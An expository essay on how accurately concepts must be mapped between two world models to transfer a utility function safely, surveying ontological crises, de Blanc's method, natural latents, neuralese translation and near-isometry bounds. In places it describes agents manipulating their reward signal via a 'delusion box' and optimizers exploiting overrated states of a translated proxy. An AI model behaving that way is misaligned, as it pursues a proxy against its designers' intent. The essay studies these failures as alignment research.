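# How precise a mapping between two models' concepts must be to transfer a utility function safely

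## Moving a utility function from one world model to another

A utility function assigns a number to each state in a world model according to how good that state is, so it applies to the world itself only indirectly. Decision theorists use utility functions to describe goals of every kind, from winning a game to keeping a room warm, and their standard rational agent takes the action that leads to the highest utility on average. A world model, or ontology, is the set of states and concepts an agent uses to represent and predict its environment. A chess program's model consists of board positions, while a household robot's might consist of rooms, chairs and coins.

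A utility function has to be transferred between world models when a learner replaces a crude model with a better one, or when people write down a goal in their own concepts and give it to a machine that represents the world in different ones. The usual proposal is a translation map, φ, that takes each state of the new model to the corresponding state or states of the old model. The old utility function then rates those states. In practice, such maps are approximate, and whether one is good enough depends on how large its errors are, where they occur, and how hard the system searches for highly rated states.

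### Why goals refer to a model

Designers could try to avoid translation by defining goals over an agent's sensory input, since the set of possible inputs stays fixed however much the agent's model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and maximizes the values in a reward channel. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate.

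Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reached a similar view from a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that an agent rewarded through its observations would choose to use it. Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then compute utility from that model. Hibbard gives the example of a dog owner whose dogs are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner cares how the dogs are doing, judges this from a mental model, and would gain nothing from a false picture of contented dogs.

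Human preferences seem to work the same way. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on human values, gives the example of a person ranking possible worlds from a few pictures. If one world contains a genocide that isn't noticeable in the pictures, the person will rank it about the same as a world without one, even though they prefer the world without it. Their preference is about a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations.

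Hibbard acknowledges a drawback of defining goals over a learned model. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must start out as a set of specifications to match against the model's structures, and the model may contain nothing that matches them.

### Ontological crises

De Blanc coined the term "ontological crisis" for the situation where an agent adopts a new model in which its original goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not refer to atoms at all, in which case the old utility function has no input.

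The simplest failure is a crash when the utility function is run on the new model. The essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model made of everyday objects. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The utility function only accepts a list of objects with shapes and colours, so the new model's output causes an error that halts the robot.

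That failure is at least visible. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that keeps acting after its world model proves wrong. Its goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which it measures by counting carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others. The programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, so they restrict the agent's hypotheses to universes made of classical atoms. The agent then encounters evidence for nuclear physics. The common-sense response would be to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, but the article, which calls this step utility rebinding, gives no formula for it. Instead, the agent adopts the simplest hypothesis still open to it, that its sensory data come from an enormous computer made of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics. It therefore tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside that computer,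 and it is not obvious how it would behave.

Sensible rebinding would still leave some cases undecided. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and the old definition doesn't specify whether it counts as carbon. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where the facts about brains may be clear but how much to care is still an open question. A translation map can therefore settle a question of value that nobody had considered.

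Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that everything humans value exists in high-level models, so people can keep their values while their picture of atoms and quarks changes radically. They would also like an account of what happens when the high-level models change, but they don't have one. *Ontology identification* predicts that the most efficient way to represent diamonds will change long before a discovery about what diamonds are made of, so new physics is unlikely to be the first reason to move a utility function. Agreement on predictions does not remove the difficulty of mapping one model's concepts to another's, because models that predict exactly the same observations can have radically different internal structures, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*.

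### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed a systematic translation from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁, for small, fully specified models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every time step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the transition probabilities. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same available actions and sensor readings.

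The translation map φ runs from new states to old ones because the utility function U is defined only on old states. Rating a new state means finding its old counterpart with φ and applying U to that, so the translated utility is the composition U∘φ. The post *REPL's and ELK* sets up the same composition for a human and a strong AI, with a learned map from the machine's states to the human's. De Blanc's φ is stochastic, meaning that it maps a new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the translated utility is the average of U over that distribution.

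De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should pair their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. To turn this into something a computer can optimize, he added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ. Together, the two maps should let each model simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one with φ, carrying out an action there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹ should give a result close to what the new model itself predicts. The same should hold with the roles reversed, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings.

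De Blanc measured the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far an approximate probability distribution q departs from a true one p. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines it, for a discrete set of outcomes x, as

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree. It is infinite when q gives probability zero to something that p allows. It also changes if p and q trade places, so somebody has to say which distribution is the true one, and de Blanc gave that role to each model's own tables. Writing D for the sum of the divergences over all states, the search looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

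Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first two terms measure how closely the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure how closely the new model simulates the old one. The formula does not include utility. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is computationally intractable for large models.

### The corridor

The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, but stepping towards the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

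De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search from random starting points, repeatedly making small changes that lowered the total mismatch. The search found several local optima. The best φ from ten runs is below. Each column shows how one new square divides among the old ones, and the third sums to less than 1 because of rounding.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
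| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original goal gives utility 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the rest. Composed with φ, it gives 1 to new square 5 and 0 to the rest. This translation is exact, and the agent should walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as nearly anyone would have said.

The mapping works less well in the middle of the corridor. Outside the middle square, φ preserves the number of steps to the nearer wall. New square 3 is two steps from both walls, and no old square is, so φ splits it almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3. The sensor data don't favor either one, because both squares give the reading "neither end". The penalty for impossible events also discourages mapping new square 3 to only one of them. If φ sent it wholly to old square 2, and φ⁻¹ stayed as de Blanc's search left it, a simulated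 step left would lead to old square 1 and from there back to new square 1. New square 2, where the step really ends, would get no probability, and the divergence would be infinite. The even split therefore results from the prediction calculation, which doesn't take anyone's preferences into account.

De Blanc observed that applying φ and then φ⁻¹ nearly recovers the starting state. This overstates the recovery for the middle square, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and lands on each of its neighbours with higher probability. The objective also adds all the discrepancies into one number, which hides where they are largest. When the printed maps are used to simulate a step right, the old model assigns probability 1 to the true destination from new squares 4 and 5, but only about 0.36 from square 3 and 0.28 from square 2.

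If φ stays the same but the goal becomes "stand on the third square", the old utilities are 0, 0, 1, 0, and the translated utilities for the five new squares are 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0. An agent that maximizes the translated utilities walks to the fourth square. This is a mistake if the person who set the goal was counting from the left, but correct if they wanted the square next to the right-hand end. The four-square model didn't distinguish these two readings because its third square satisfied both.

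### Errors, averages and search

To speak of a mistake at all, one needs the intended utility, written U\* here: the value that the new model's states really have by the standard the old function's author had in mind. The error at a new state s is the translated utility minus the intended utility,

error(s) = U(φ(s)) − U\*(s),

so a positive error means that the translation overrates the state. For the third-square goal, the two readings give these errors.

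| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Intended, counting from the left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | −0.504 | +1 | 0 |
| Intended, next to the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | +0.496 | 0 | 0 |

Two summaries of such a row matter later. The worst-case error is the largest error at any single state, ignoring sign. The average error is the mean size of the error over a base distribution, the ordinary spread of situations in which somebody measures the map's quality. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, the average error is about 0.30 when the goal-setter counted from the left and about 0.10 when the goal-setter meant the square next to the right end. The worst-case errors are 1 and 0.496, respectively. In the second case the error does no harm to a maximizer, because square 4 still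 ranks highest and is in fact the best square.

The average error depends heavily on the base distribution. Suppose the goal-setter counted from the left, and during testing the agent spent 98 percent of its time on squares 1, 2 and 5 and one percent on each of squares 3 and 4. The average error drops to about 0.015 with no change to φ, and a tester would probably call the translation excellent. The worst-case error is still 1, and an agent that seeks the highest translated utility still goes to square 4, where the intended utility is zero.

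This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for a goal, tends to stop tracking the goal once somebody optimizes the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players do tend to be better, but the trend is weaker among players selected for extreme height, so the team will be worse than the general trend suggests. They also describe a more severe version, in which strong optimization pushes a system out of the range where proxy and goal were correlated, often with little or no warning from its behaviour under weaker optimization.

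A translated utility function is a proxy in this sense. If its average error is small, most states drawn at random from the base distribution will have errors near that average. But in a search for the top-rated state, any state that the translation overrates by enough will rank at the top. The usual quality measures for a translation map are nevertheless averages or overall scores, whether they total mismatched predictions, as de Blanc did, check how well the map preserves distances, or compare translated vectors between two neural networks. How small must the error be, and in which states, when a system searches for whatever the translated function rates highest?

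## What theorems about matching predictions guarantee

Two models' predictions are much easier to compare than their concepts. If a person and a machine predict the same observations, each one's model might contain the other's concepts in some form, and a utility function written in one model's concepts might carry over to the other. A few theorems show what matching predictions imply about concepts, rewards and the vectors inside neural networks.

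### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell study two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observables with its own latent variable, A for Alice and B for Bob. Alice wants a guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever latent Bob uses. That function would be a translation map for a single concept.

The guarantee requires a latent to satisfy two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A latent satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so that it accounts for all the dependence between them. The bias of a loaded die mediates between repeated rolls, because the early rolls help to predict the later ones only by revealing the bias. A latent satisfies redundancy if each observable alone determines it, as any small patch of a photographed bicycle might reveal the bicycle's colour. A latent with both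 properties is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and chunks far enough apart have roughly independent molecular states given the temperature.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the entropy of Alice's latent given one observable, H(A|X₁) or H(A|X₂). This is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who has seen that observable, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other given Bob's latent, I(X₁;X₂|B). The theorem is

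H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

For two observables the proof takes two steps. Someone who knows B can learn more about A by looking at X₁, and their remaining uncertainty is then at most H(A|X₁). So

H(A|B) ≤ I(A;X₁|B) + H(A|X₁).

The first term on the right is the information about A that X₁ adds to B. Since X₂ nearly determines A, X₁ can't carry much more information about A than it carries about X₂, and mediation limits that amount:

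I(A;X₁|B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|B) + H(A|X₂).

Putting the second line into the first gives the theorem. If all the errors are zero, Bob's latent determines Alice's exactly.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. A concept that Alice can recover from every latent Bob might choose must therefore follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Many things that people value fail this condition. In the example from *The Pointers Problem*, no picture determines whether the unseen genocide took place, so another model of the same pictures is not guaranteed to represent it.

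Exact natural latents are fragile, too. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post from June 2026, considers two observers who see the same fair coin toss, which is a one-bit natural latent. If the second observer instead sees an unrelated toss one time in a hundred, the two observations still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the observers can no longer each compute an informative quantity that is certain to match the other's.

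For some concepts, the approximation error stays above a fixed level however much data there is. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, the sequel from July 2026, considers an example in which Alice and Bob see separate runs of rolls of one biased die, and the concept is the die's exact bias. The bias mediates perfectly between the runs. But however long the runs are, Bob's adds about half a bit to what Alice's reveals about the bias, because doubling the sample halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information. For a coarser concept, such as whether a coin favours heads, the error shrinks as the runs get longer.

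### Where the error sits in the coin example

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example uses a coarse concept of this kind. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches of flips are the observables. The median of the first batch serves as Alice's latent, and the bias serves as Bob's.

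The batches are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. The first batch determines its own median. The only error is in predicting that median from the second batch, and it averages 0.058 bits. The theorem limits the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, to twice that, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so counting them separately lowers the limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

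These are averages over every result the second batch could have. Wentworth and Lorell check their figure by noting that the median should be in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens 6 percent of the time. Splitting the average by the second batch's result supports this. Batches with 47 to 53 percent heads account for about 80 percent of the 0.058 bits, and widening the range to 45 to 55 percent raises the share to about 97 percent. When the second batch has 47 to 53 percent heads, the remaining uncertainty about the first median averages about 0.78 bits out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.012 bits otherwise. A second batch with exactly 500 heads gives no information about the first median.

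A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right answer with high probability. For a concept with two values it does, because the best guess has a probability of error of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Carol's limit of 0.058 bits therefore allows an error rate of up to about 3 percent. The obvious translation, "heads if the bias is above one half", is wrong in about 1.3 percent of cases.

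Suppose the goal is a majority of heads in the first batch, and a system has to pursue it using only the coin's bias. If the system can pick any coin, it picks one that always lands heads, and the translation works perfectly. If it can pick only coins with a bias between 0.499 and 0.501, the same translation is wrong nearly half the time. The average error over all coins is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the system will avoid the coins where the translation often fails or be limited to them.

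### When the predictions only nearly agree

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, had already found that the guarantee can fail without this assumption. In their counterexample, X₁ is a string of a million random bits sent through a communication channel, and X₂ is the output. Alice is nearly certain that the channel copies its input, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to a fault that makes the output unrelated noise. Bob is nearly certain that the output is unrelated noise, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to a copy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects the two strings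 to be almost independent.

Bob's empty latent qualifies because its mediation error is only about a billionth of a bit under Bob's own probabilities. The latent leaves a million bits unexplained if the channel copies its input, but Bob gives that case a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, while Alice expects it nearly every time. The appendix to the 2025 paper gives a rule for how far one distribution inherits another's independence structure. The rule implies that if Bob's latent had mediated exactly, a disagreement of 50 bits could have left at most about 50 bits of Alice's message unexplained. The rest of the million bits are left unexplained because of the mediation error, which is negligible when averaged over Bob's probabilities.

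Whether 50 bits counts as close agreement is debatable. To adopt Bob's view, Alice would need evidence as strong as 50 fair coins all landing heads, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two distributions are intuitively very different. One commenter on the post argued that a short but decisive piece of evidence should be able to change a model's concepts, and that a better measure of distance would account for interventions as well as observations. But the channel can carry any number of bits while the divergence stays at 50, so the divergence alone can't limit how far two approximately natural latents differ.

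### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) bounded the lost reward, which is closer to what transferring a utility function requires. They studied pairs of neural networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors, which they called neuralese. They wanted to translate between these vectors and English phrases, but had no paired examples to learn from because nobody speaks both languages. They proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation.

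A phrase's score as a translation of a vector is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief a listener would form from the vector and the belief it would form from the phrase, averaged over the contexts in which speakers are likely to use both messages. The dictionary pairs each vector with the phrase that has the lowest score.

Their first proposition covers a simple game in which a speaker sends one message and the listener takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the score is at most D, translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D), compared with a listener who shares the speaker's language. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which says that if two beliefs have a divergence of D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). A listener with the translated belief can therefore overrate the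 action it takes by at most √(D/2) and underrate the best action by at most the same amount, so it loses at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

| Average divergence D | Largest loss allowed, √(2D) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 |

Because of the square root, cutting the permitted loss by a factor of ten means cutting the divergence by a factor of a hundred. Losses as large as the bound allows can actually occur. Suppose the speaker's message means that the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of one outcome, and the translation gives even odds. The divergence is about 0.02. A listener betting on the outcome is now indifferent, so it may bet on the less likely one. Its chance of winning is then 0.4 instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.2, which is about the most the bound allows.

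The same average can also come from errors concentrated in a rare context. Suppose the translation is perfect in 49 contexts out of 50. In the fiftieth, the speaker is certain of an outcome, but the translation leaves the listener only 37 percent sure of it. The divergence in that context is about 1, so D is again 0.02. The listener bets on the other outcome there and loses the whole reward, but this lowers its average reward by only 0.02 because the context is rare. If the listener's own choices made that context the usual one, it would lose nearly the whole reward on average.

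The published proof doesn't cover such a change. It averages the divergence over contexts in which speakers use both messages, but averages the reward over the ordinary distribution of contexts, and treats the two averages as interchangeable. When they differ, the bound doesn't follow from the stated score.

Andreas and colleagues also describe a case in which the most accurate translation can lead to the wrong action. One language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker has a large hexagon in mind, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. "Many" describes a hexagon better, but it also covers a small shape, so the listener may pull the wrong lever. "Few" is false, but it guarantees the right lever because the only shape it describes is large. The √(2D) bound doesn't help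 here because the speaker is certain and "many" leaves the listener evenly divided, so the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, and the permitted loss exceeds the whole reward.

Andreas and colleagues preferred the truthful translation anyway, because they wanted people to form correct beliefs about what a network was communicating. The choice is less clear for a utility function, because a map that preserves descriptions can still produce a wrong ranking of the options if the old language lacks a distinction that the reward depends on.

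In their hardest test, two cars had to cross a map without seeing or hitting each other. Pairs of networks with a common code earned an average reward of 1.93. When a network instead received translated messages from a replay of a human's game, the average reward was 1.54 with the belief-matching dictionary and 1.35 with a random one. The proposition's assumptions don't hold in a game with many steps, so these results can't confirm the bound, but they suggest that the losses can be large.

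### Similar predictions from dissimilar representations

Researchers usually look for a neural network's concepts in its embeddings, and there too an exact theorem weakens when predictions match only approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers a family of models that includes many image classifiers and language models that predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such a model turns an input x into an embedding f(x) and has a vector g(y) for every possible label or next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so labels whose vectors point the same way as the embedding get high probabilities.

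Earlier work showed that if two such models have embeddings of the same dimension, give identical probabilities for every input, and use every dimension of their vector space, then an invertible linear map takes one model's embeddings to the other's. That map could transfer a utility function defined on a concept in the first model to the second model without error.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that this fails when the probabilities are only nearly identical, however small the average Kullback-Leibler divergence is. Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, with the label vectors arranged around a circle and each input's embedding close to the vector of its most likely label. Shuffling the labels around the circle, and moving each cluster of embeddings along with its label, produces a second model. Both models give every input the same top label, but the clusters have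 different neighbours, so the models disagree about the runners-up. Lengthening all the label vectors without moving the embeddings makes each model more confident in the top label and shrinks the probability left for the runners-up towards zero.

In a simulation, increasing the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of embeddings is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001. A linear translator would fail completely between these models. A nonlinear translator might still succeed because the shuffle leaves each cluster intact, so the theorem limits only linear translation.

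Trained networks show a similar but milder effect. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, but the correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. The divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so this is evidence about networks that perform equally well, not about networks that make nearly identical predictions.

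Models with close predictions do have similar representations if the measure of closeness gives enough weight to improbable labels. The 2025 paper defines a distance based on log probabilities, which takes the worst case over nearly all the labels but averages variation across inputs. If two models are within ε by this distance and their embeddings have M dimensions, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where 0 is a perfect match. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.0005 for a language model with 1,000 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 models had only two dimensions but were still too far apart for the bound to be informative.

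Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved a similar result for a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits, which are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. They also worked out when Kullback-Leibler divergence is enough. If both models give every label a probability of at least τ on essentially every input, then

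(logit distance)² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × divergence.

The bound is weak because it divides by τ. It is useful only if the divergence is about as small as τ, and τ can't exceed one divided by the number of labels. For a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 0.00002, and usually far less. No proof can improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic factors.

The difference matters in distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In experiments on an image dataset, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match logits kept the teacher's human-interpretable concepts in a form a linear classifier could read. Students trained in the usual way, by minimizing Kullback-Leibler divergence, largely lost them. This is a reason to prefer students trained on logits when transferring a utility function defined on those concepts, even if both kinds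 of student predict the labels equally well.

### When an agent changes which situations occur

All these bounds average over a distribution fixed in advance. For natural latents, it is the distribution of observations that Alice and Bob agree on; for neuralese, the contexts in which speakers use both messages; and for embeddings, the data on which the researchers compare the models. As in the corridor, a system that seeks highly rated situations changes how often each one occurs, so the average may no longer describe the situations it encounters.

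An average error of exactly zero would remain zero if the change in distribution only made some of the original situations more or less common. Zero average error means that any errors are confined to a set of situations with total probability zero, and making the other situations more common can't create one. It guarantees nothing about situations to which the original distribution gave no probability, and a capable system may be the first to bring these about.

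Two models can also predict the same observations but differ about the effects of actions. Both might predict a storm when a barometer falls, even though low pressure causes both events in one model and the barometer causes the storm in the other. Their predictions match until someone holds the needle in place. De Blanc's method partly avoids this problem because it compares predictions separately for each action and gives every state equal weight, however rarely it occurs.

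## What a nearly distance-preserving map guarantees

A guarantee that holds at every state still holds however an agent changes which situations occur. Geometry has theorems that give such guarantees for models that represent concepts as points in a space, as neural networks do with embeddings. The distance between two points measures how differently the model treats the two concepts, so a map between two models that preserves distances also preserves how similar the concepts are to one another.

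### Distortion at every pair, or on average

An isometry is a map that preserves every distance exactly. Rotations, reflections and shifts are all isometries. A near-isometry changes distances only slightly. By the definition that Väisälä (2001), in *A survey of nearisometries*, uses, a map φ is an ε-near-isometry if every pair of points x and y satisfies

|x − y| − ε ≤ |φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |x − y| + ε.

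A weaker condition is that distances change little on average over all pairs. Suppose two models share 1,000 concepts, each a vector of length 1, and the map places 999 of them exactly but sends the last one to the point opposite its correct position. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include the misplaced concept, and no distance between unit vectors can change by more than 2, so the average change is at most 0.004. But under the definition above, ε may have to be close to its maximum of 2.

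### Stability theorems

In 1945 Hyers and Ulam proved that a uniform near-isometry of a whole space must lie close to an exact isometry. Suppose φ maps a Euclidean space onto itself, leaves the origin in place and changes no distance by more than ε. Then there is an isometry T such that

|φ(x) − T(x)| ≤ 2ε for every point x.

Hyers and Ulam proved a bound of 10ε, and Omladič and Šemrl proved the best possible bound, 2ε, in 1995. Šemrl (2025), in *Approximate isometries of Hilbert spaces*, gives the construction of T: T(x) is the limit of φ(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ as n grows. φ distorts distances by at most ε, however large they are, so dividing by 2ⁿ shrinks the distortion to zero in the limit.

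Šemrl also covers maps into a space with more dimensions, which applies when the old model has more dimensions than the new one. The component of φ(x) in the image of T is still within 2ε of T(x), but φ(x) itself can lie up to √(6ε|x| + ε²) away from that image. With ε = 0.01 and |x| = 1, that distance is about 0.25.

The construction needs points arbitrarily far from the origin, whereas embeddings usually fill a bounded region. For a ball in n dimensions, Väisälä's survey gives a bound of 10n^(3/2) × ε instead of 2ε. With 1,000 dimensions the multiplier is about 316,000, so guaranteeing that no point is misplaced by more than 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.0000003. Some dependence on n is unavoidable. Matoušková constructed maps that change every distance by an arbitrarily small percentage but differ from every isometry by at least 0.7 somewhere in the unit ball. With 10 percent distortion,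 however, this construction takes more than 10¹⁴ dimensions, so it doesn't show that maps between embeddings with a few thousand dimensions can deviate this much. The known bounds on the constant for such embeddings are very far apart.

The guarantee also weakens when the points lie close to a flat surface. Suppose four concepts lie at the corners of a rectangle 1 unit long and 0.1 wide. The long side separates two topics, and the short side separates a good outcome from a bad one. A map that swaps the good and bad outcomes for one topic but not the other keeps both short distances and changes the other four by only about 0.005. No rotation or reflection of the whole rectangle undoes the swap. (Väisälä describes a similar map that flips a single corner.) Halving the width cuts the distortion to a quarter, so preserving distances protects a value distinction least when the good and bad outcomes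 are close together in the embedding.

When the error is small only on average, the relevant theorems concern Procrustes alignment, a method that rotates or reflects one set of points to minimize its total squared distance from another. Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2018), in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*, bounded the misplacement that remains after the best alignment. For unit vectors, let γ be the root-mean-square difference between the two models' tables of cosines, and let ω be the root-mean-square spread of the points in their narrowest direction. If γ is at most ω²/2, their theorem gives

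root-mean-square misplacement ≤ (1 + √2) γ/ω.

The condition is demanding. The squared spreads of unit vectors over d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so ω can't exceed 1/√d. With 1,000 dimensions, the cosines must therefore agree to within 0.0005, and the bound on misplacement is then no smaller than 0.038.

Even so, the bound limits how many points can be badly misplaced, but not which ones, as Arias-Castro and colleagues point out in a remark on approximate embedding. With a root-mean-square misplacement of 0.038, up to 14 concepts in 10,000 could be off by 1 or more, and they could be the 14 that the utility function rates highest. The Hyers-Ulam theorem doesn't help here, because it requires a limit on the distortion of every pair, and the average doesn't provide a useful one.

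### A perfect isometry can reverse values

A map with no distortion can still be unsafe for transferring a utility function. Suppose health and wealth are at the top corners of a square, with illness below health and poverty below wealth, and a concept's utility is its height. Reflecting the square top to bottom swaps health with illness and wealth with poverty. The reflection preserves every distance, so it meets the conditions of the stability theorems with ε = 0, but an agent that maximizes the translated utility will pursue illness or poverty.

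Eight isometries map the square onto itself. Two preserve the utilities and two reverse them. The other four make the ratings depend on topic instead of on whether a concept is good or bad, so one good concept and one bad one tie for the highest rating. A theorem that places φ close to some isometry does not determine which of the eight it is close to.

Known translations, or anchors, can identify the correct distance-preserving map if there are enough of them. In n dimensions, this takes at least n + 1 anchors that don't all lie in one hyperplane, a flat subspace with n − 1 dimensions. If they do, a reflection in that hyperplane leaves every anchor in place but reverses the direction perpendicular to it. A thousand-dimensional embedding therefore needs at least 1,001 anchors. If these hardly vary in the direction that represents value, a small error in placing them can hide a reversal.

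Real sets of concepts are much less regular than a square. If no rearrangement of the concepts preserves all the distances, the distances alone identify the correct match, but only if they are accurate enough. In the thin rectangle, noise of 0.005 is enough to make the correct map and the one that reverses a topic fit about equally well.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a result that could narrow the choice further. Suppose two networks of similar layered design solve the same hard task, using no more units than they need. If linear maps relate their activations at two adjacent layers, each unit in the earlier layer of one network must match a single unit in the other, up to a scale factor. This is because the nonlinear step between layers acts on each unit separately, so if a rotation mixes the units before that step, no linear map can undo the effect afterwards.

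The theorem would rule out most rotations, but not every reversal. For ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the definition of a match allows any nonzero scale factor, including a negative one, so a unit can match its own reversal. Softplus units use a smooth version of ReLU, and their scale factor must be 1, which rules out such a match.

### From misplaced points to utility errors

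Suppose every state s of the new model has a correct counterpart s\* in the old one, so that the intended utility of s is U(s\*). If the map misplaces every point by at most δ, and utility changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

|U(φ(s)) − U(s\*)| ≤ L |φ(s) − s\*| ≤ Lδ.

If L is 2 and δ is 0.05, for example, the translated utility is off by at most 0.1 at every state, including untested ones. This bound doesn't establish how much worse an optimizer would do because of an error that size. If δ is only the average misplacement, Lδ limits only the average error.

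The bound gives no guarantee for utility functions with a sharp threshold. Suppose a drug dose has utility 1 up to a safe limit and 0 above it. Two doses on either side of the limit can be arbitrarily close and still differ in utility by 1, so no finite L exists, and any dose within δ of the limit may get the wrong utility. Replacing the step with a ramp of width w makes L equal to 1/w and the error at most δ/w, but doses on the ramp then have utilities that nobody intended.

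A linear utility function is the easiest case. Let U(v) = u·v, where u and all the embeddings v are unit vectors, so utility ranges from −1 to 1 and L is 1. If the cosine between a translated vector and its correct target is c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c). The utility error can be as large as that distance when u is parallel to the difference between the two vectors.

| Cosine with the correct target | Largest possible utility error |
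|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 |
| 0.99995 | 0.01 |

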